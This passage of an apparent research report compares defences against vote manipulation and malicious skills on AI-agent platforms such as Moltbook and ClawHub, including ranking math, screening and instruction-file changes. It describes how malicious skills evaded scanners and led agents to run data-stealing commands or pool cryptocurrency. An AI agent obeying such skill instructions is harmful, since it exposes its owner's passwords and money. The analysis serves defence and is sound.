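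The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a platform hid the counts but kept the sorting, because no condition did both. Most of the models chose about equally from all positions when the order was random, which suggests that a sorted list without numbers might have little influence on them. But every agent saw all 48 titles. In a feed that returns ten posts out of thousands, sorting decides which posts an agent sees, so its effect should be much larger. Larooij and Törnberg's simulation supports this, since hiding the counts changed little while the feed still ranked posts by reposts.

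An agent's owner can do part of this without the platform's help. The ordinary software that fetches the feed could remove the counts and shuffle the posts before the model reads them. It would also have to remove scores that depend on popularity, such as the search score that misled Silverfort's agent on ClawHub. It couldn't restore posts the server left out.

Hiding counts also removes useful information. A tool with thousands of long-term users may be safer than a new one, because some of those users would probably have noticed a serious fault. Outsiders lose a way to check the platform, too. Researchers noticed the implausible six-figure scores on Moltbook because the totals were public.

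### Making votes count for less

In the worked example of selection, where manipulative posts make up 5% of posts and have an engagement advantage of 1.3, exposure rises in proportion to engagement (an exponent of 1) or to its square (an exponent of 2). A platform could aim for an exponent of 0.5, the square root, so that a post with four times the engagement gets twice the exposure. With an exponent of 0, engagement has no effect, as in a random or newest-first feed.

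If a filter removes a fraction f of manipulative posts before anyone sees them, their odds change in each round by this factor:

1.3^exponent × (1 − f)

The table shows what happens with a weak filter that catches 15% of manipulative posts.

| Exponent | Factor per round | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 20 rounds | Filter needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 66% | 99% | 41% |
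| 1 | 1.11 | 12% | 28% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.0% | 0.2% | none |

With the square root, the share of manipulative posts shrinks even if the filter misses 85% of them. The last row assumes that manipulative authors post no more often than others, which wasn't true of Moltbook's cryptocurrency spammers.

Changing the formula for a post's score may not change the exponent. In a list sorted only by votes, for example, using the square root of each post's votes leaves the order the same. To flatten exposure, the platform has to give lower-ranked posts more of the top places, for instance by drawing each feed at random with better odds for popular posts. Distributing half of all exposure at random and half in proportion to engagement would give manipulative posts an advantage of 1.13 to 1.15 before filtering, compared with 1.14 if exposure were proportional to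 the square root of engagement.

Flatter exposure also makes forging votes less effective, since a forger needs four times the votes to double a post's exposure under the square-root rule. But good posts lose exposure along with bad ones. An excellent post with four times the usual engagement gets half the exposure it would get under the proportional rule.

A platform could also ignore votes beyond a fixed number, say 50. This stops leading posts from pulling further ahead, but the first 50 votes still help a forger as much as before. The logarithm in ClawHub's search score has a similar weakness.

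### Reserving places for untested items

A search engine that ranks by popularity gives new web pages few visitors, so even good ones stay unpopular. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposes filling about one place in ten with pages nobody has seen yet, in random order. The remaining pages fill the other places in order of popularity, and the top place can be reserved for the most popular page.

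Researchers tried a simple version on a website with several thousand jokes and quotations. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers saw the items ranked by popularity. For a randomly chosen group of them, new items appeared just below twentieth place. The share of votes that rated an item funny was about 60% higher in that group than among the other volunteers. The volunteers could easily judge a joke, and the site had no known attackers.

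Reserving one place in ten for randomly chosen posts would hardly slow the growth of manipulative posts. If 10% of exposure is random and the rest is proportional to engagement, the advantage of manipulative posts falls only from 1.3 to about 1.27, and a filter would still have to catch 21% of them to stop their growth. Reserved places are more useful against herding, because they give good posts that had an unlucky start another chance.

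Reserved places for new posts would probably have more effect with agents than with people. Pandey and colleagues used search logs in which visits fell with the 1.5th power of rank, so the tenth result received about a thirtieth as many visits as the first. If an agent reads all ten posts it requests, a new post in a reserved tenth place gets the same basic exposure as the top post.

That also makes the reserved places attractive to spammers. If 90 honest new posts compete for them and an attacker adds 810, the attacker gets 90% of the reserved exposure without receiving any votes. The platform would need to limit entries per owner. A skills registry would also have to screen entries before showing them, because a malicious skill can steal passwords the first time an agent uses it.

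### Screening before ranking

Screening can keep an item out of the ranking, so that forged downloads can't promote it. After the attacks of early February 2026, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and a scanner called ClawScan. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that these checks flag as malicious. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills between February and May, which had evaded the checks in several ways.

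- Two skills posed as assistants for TradingView users and sent the agent to a web page with a command to run. The command installed a program that steals data from Macs. More than 300 skills in the original attacks had used the same trick, but ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the two and gave no verdict on the other.
- One skill hid a malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip files that large.
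- One skill gave financial advice, and fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server each time. The links in the list earned the publisher commissions. The publisher could change the list at any time after the skill had passed screening.
- One skill had agents pool their cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents.

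The last two skills did their harm mainly through plain instructions, which a scanner built to find malicious code can easily miss. OpenClaw removed all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

Unit 42 doesn't report how many malicious skills the scanners blocked, so we can't calculate a catch rate from these cases. ClawHub may well catch more than the 12% to 41% that would stop growth in the example. But stopping growth isn't enough for skills, because one installed skill that steals passwords can do more harm than many manipulative posts.

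### Changing the instructions

Editing Moltbook's instruction files is another way to change how agents post and vote. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to these files and compared activity before and after each one.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes, not every few hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
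| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day | First-day actions per agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post becomes public; looser advice on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
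| About 1 March | New checklist that includes upvoting and discourages needless posts | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The timing fits Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that limits and checklist steps change behaviour while advice doesn't, but several of the effects are probably smaller than they look.

After the limits of 8 February, new agents still averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, more than the supposed maximum of three. They averaged about 0.4 comments, far below the maximum of 20. The number of new agents nearly tripled, and token-claiming spam surged the next day. Many of the newcomers may therefore have come only to claim tokens.

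The ban on cryptocurrency promotion coincided with a general decline in posting. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, and the published shares imply that other posts in the same submolt fell by about 79%. The decline after 1 March partly reversed the previous week's surge.

The puzzle may have worked better than Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest. The share of posts that were verified fell from 60.3% to 27.6%. If unverified posts stayed hidden, visible posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, and much of the extra spam may never have reached a reader.

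The evidence on voting is the weakest. The new checklist included a step to upvote everything the agents "genuinely enjoy". Over the next four days, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. These figures hardly show that the step made agents vote more, and they don't measure whether agents voted well. A more useful step might be to check a post's main claim before upvoting it and to downvote posts that ask readers to run commands.

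Editing the file takes almost no effort, and the change reaches most active agents within half an hour. Anyone who breaks into the server could do the same and direct the votes of the whole site.

### What readers can do

Agents can use popularity to decide what to look at without treating it as proof of safety. Before an agent installs a skill, its owner can require it to read all the files, check who published them and ask permission for anything that involves passwords or money. Unit 42 also recommends comparing the connections a skill makes with those its documentation describes, which could reveal a skill that fetches new instructions after passing a scan. These checks reduce the harm from each exposure, whether the skill's popularity is genuine or forged, but they take time and computing power, and a careless agent may skip them.

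Telling an agent to distrust the crowd is less reliable, since it may then ignore correct peers too. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study by Qu and others in which agreement among wrong peers harmed models' answers more than agreement among correct peers improved them. An agent that can check a claim itself may therefore do better by forming its own view before seeing others' views.

### The designs compared

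Some of these designs depend on others. For example, reserved places need a limit per owner, and a flatter ranking needs at least a weak filter.

| Design | What it weakens | Main cost | Tests with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tallies | Agents' influence on people's feeds | The platform must identify agents | None known |
| One vote per owner | Votes from many accounts | Owners must verify themselves | None known |
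| Personhood credentials | Votes from many fake owners | Excludes people without documents; gives issuers power | None known |
| Trust-weighted votes | Votes from accounts that few others trust | Newcomers count for little | None known |
| Hidden counts | Herding | Readers and auditors lose information | Yes, with songs and on a simulated platform |
| Flatter exposure | The reward for extra engagement | Good posts also lose exposure | None known; calculation only |
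| Reserved places | The effect of early luck | Some exposure goes to bad items | None known; one test with people |
| Screening | The supply of harmful items | False alarms and delay | In use on ClawHub, catch rate unknown |
| Checklist changes | Harmful habits of posting and voting | Gives the operator control over votes | Before-and-after data from Moltbook |
| Checks by the reader | Harm after exposure | Time and computing power | Only on resisting wrong peers |
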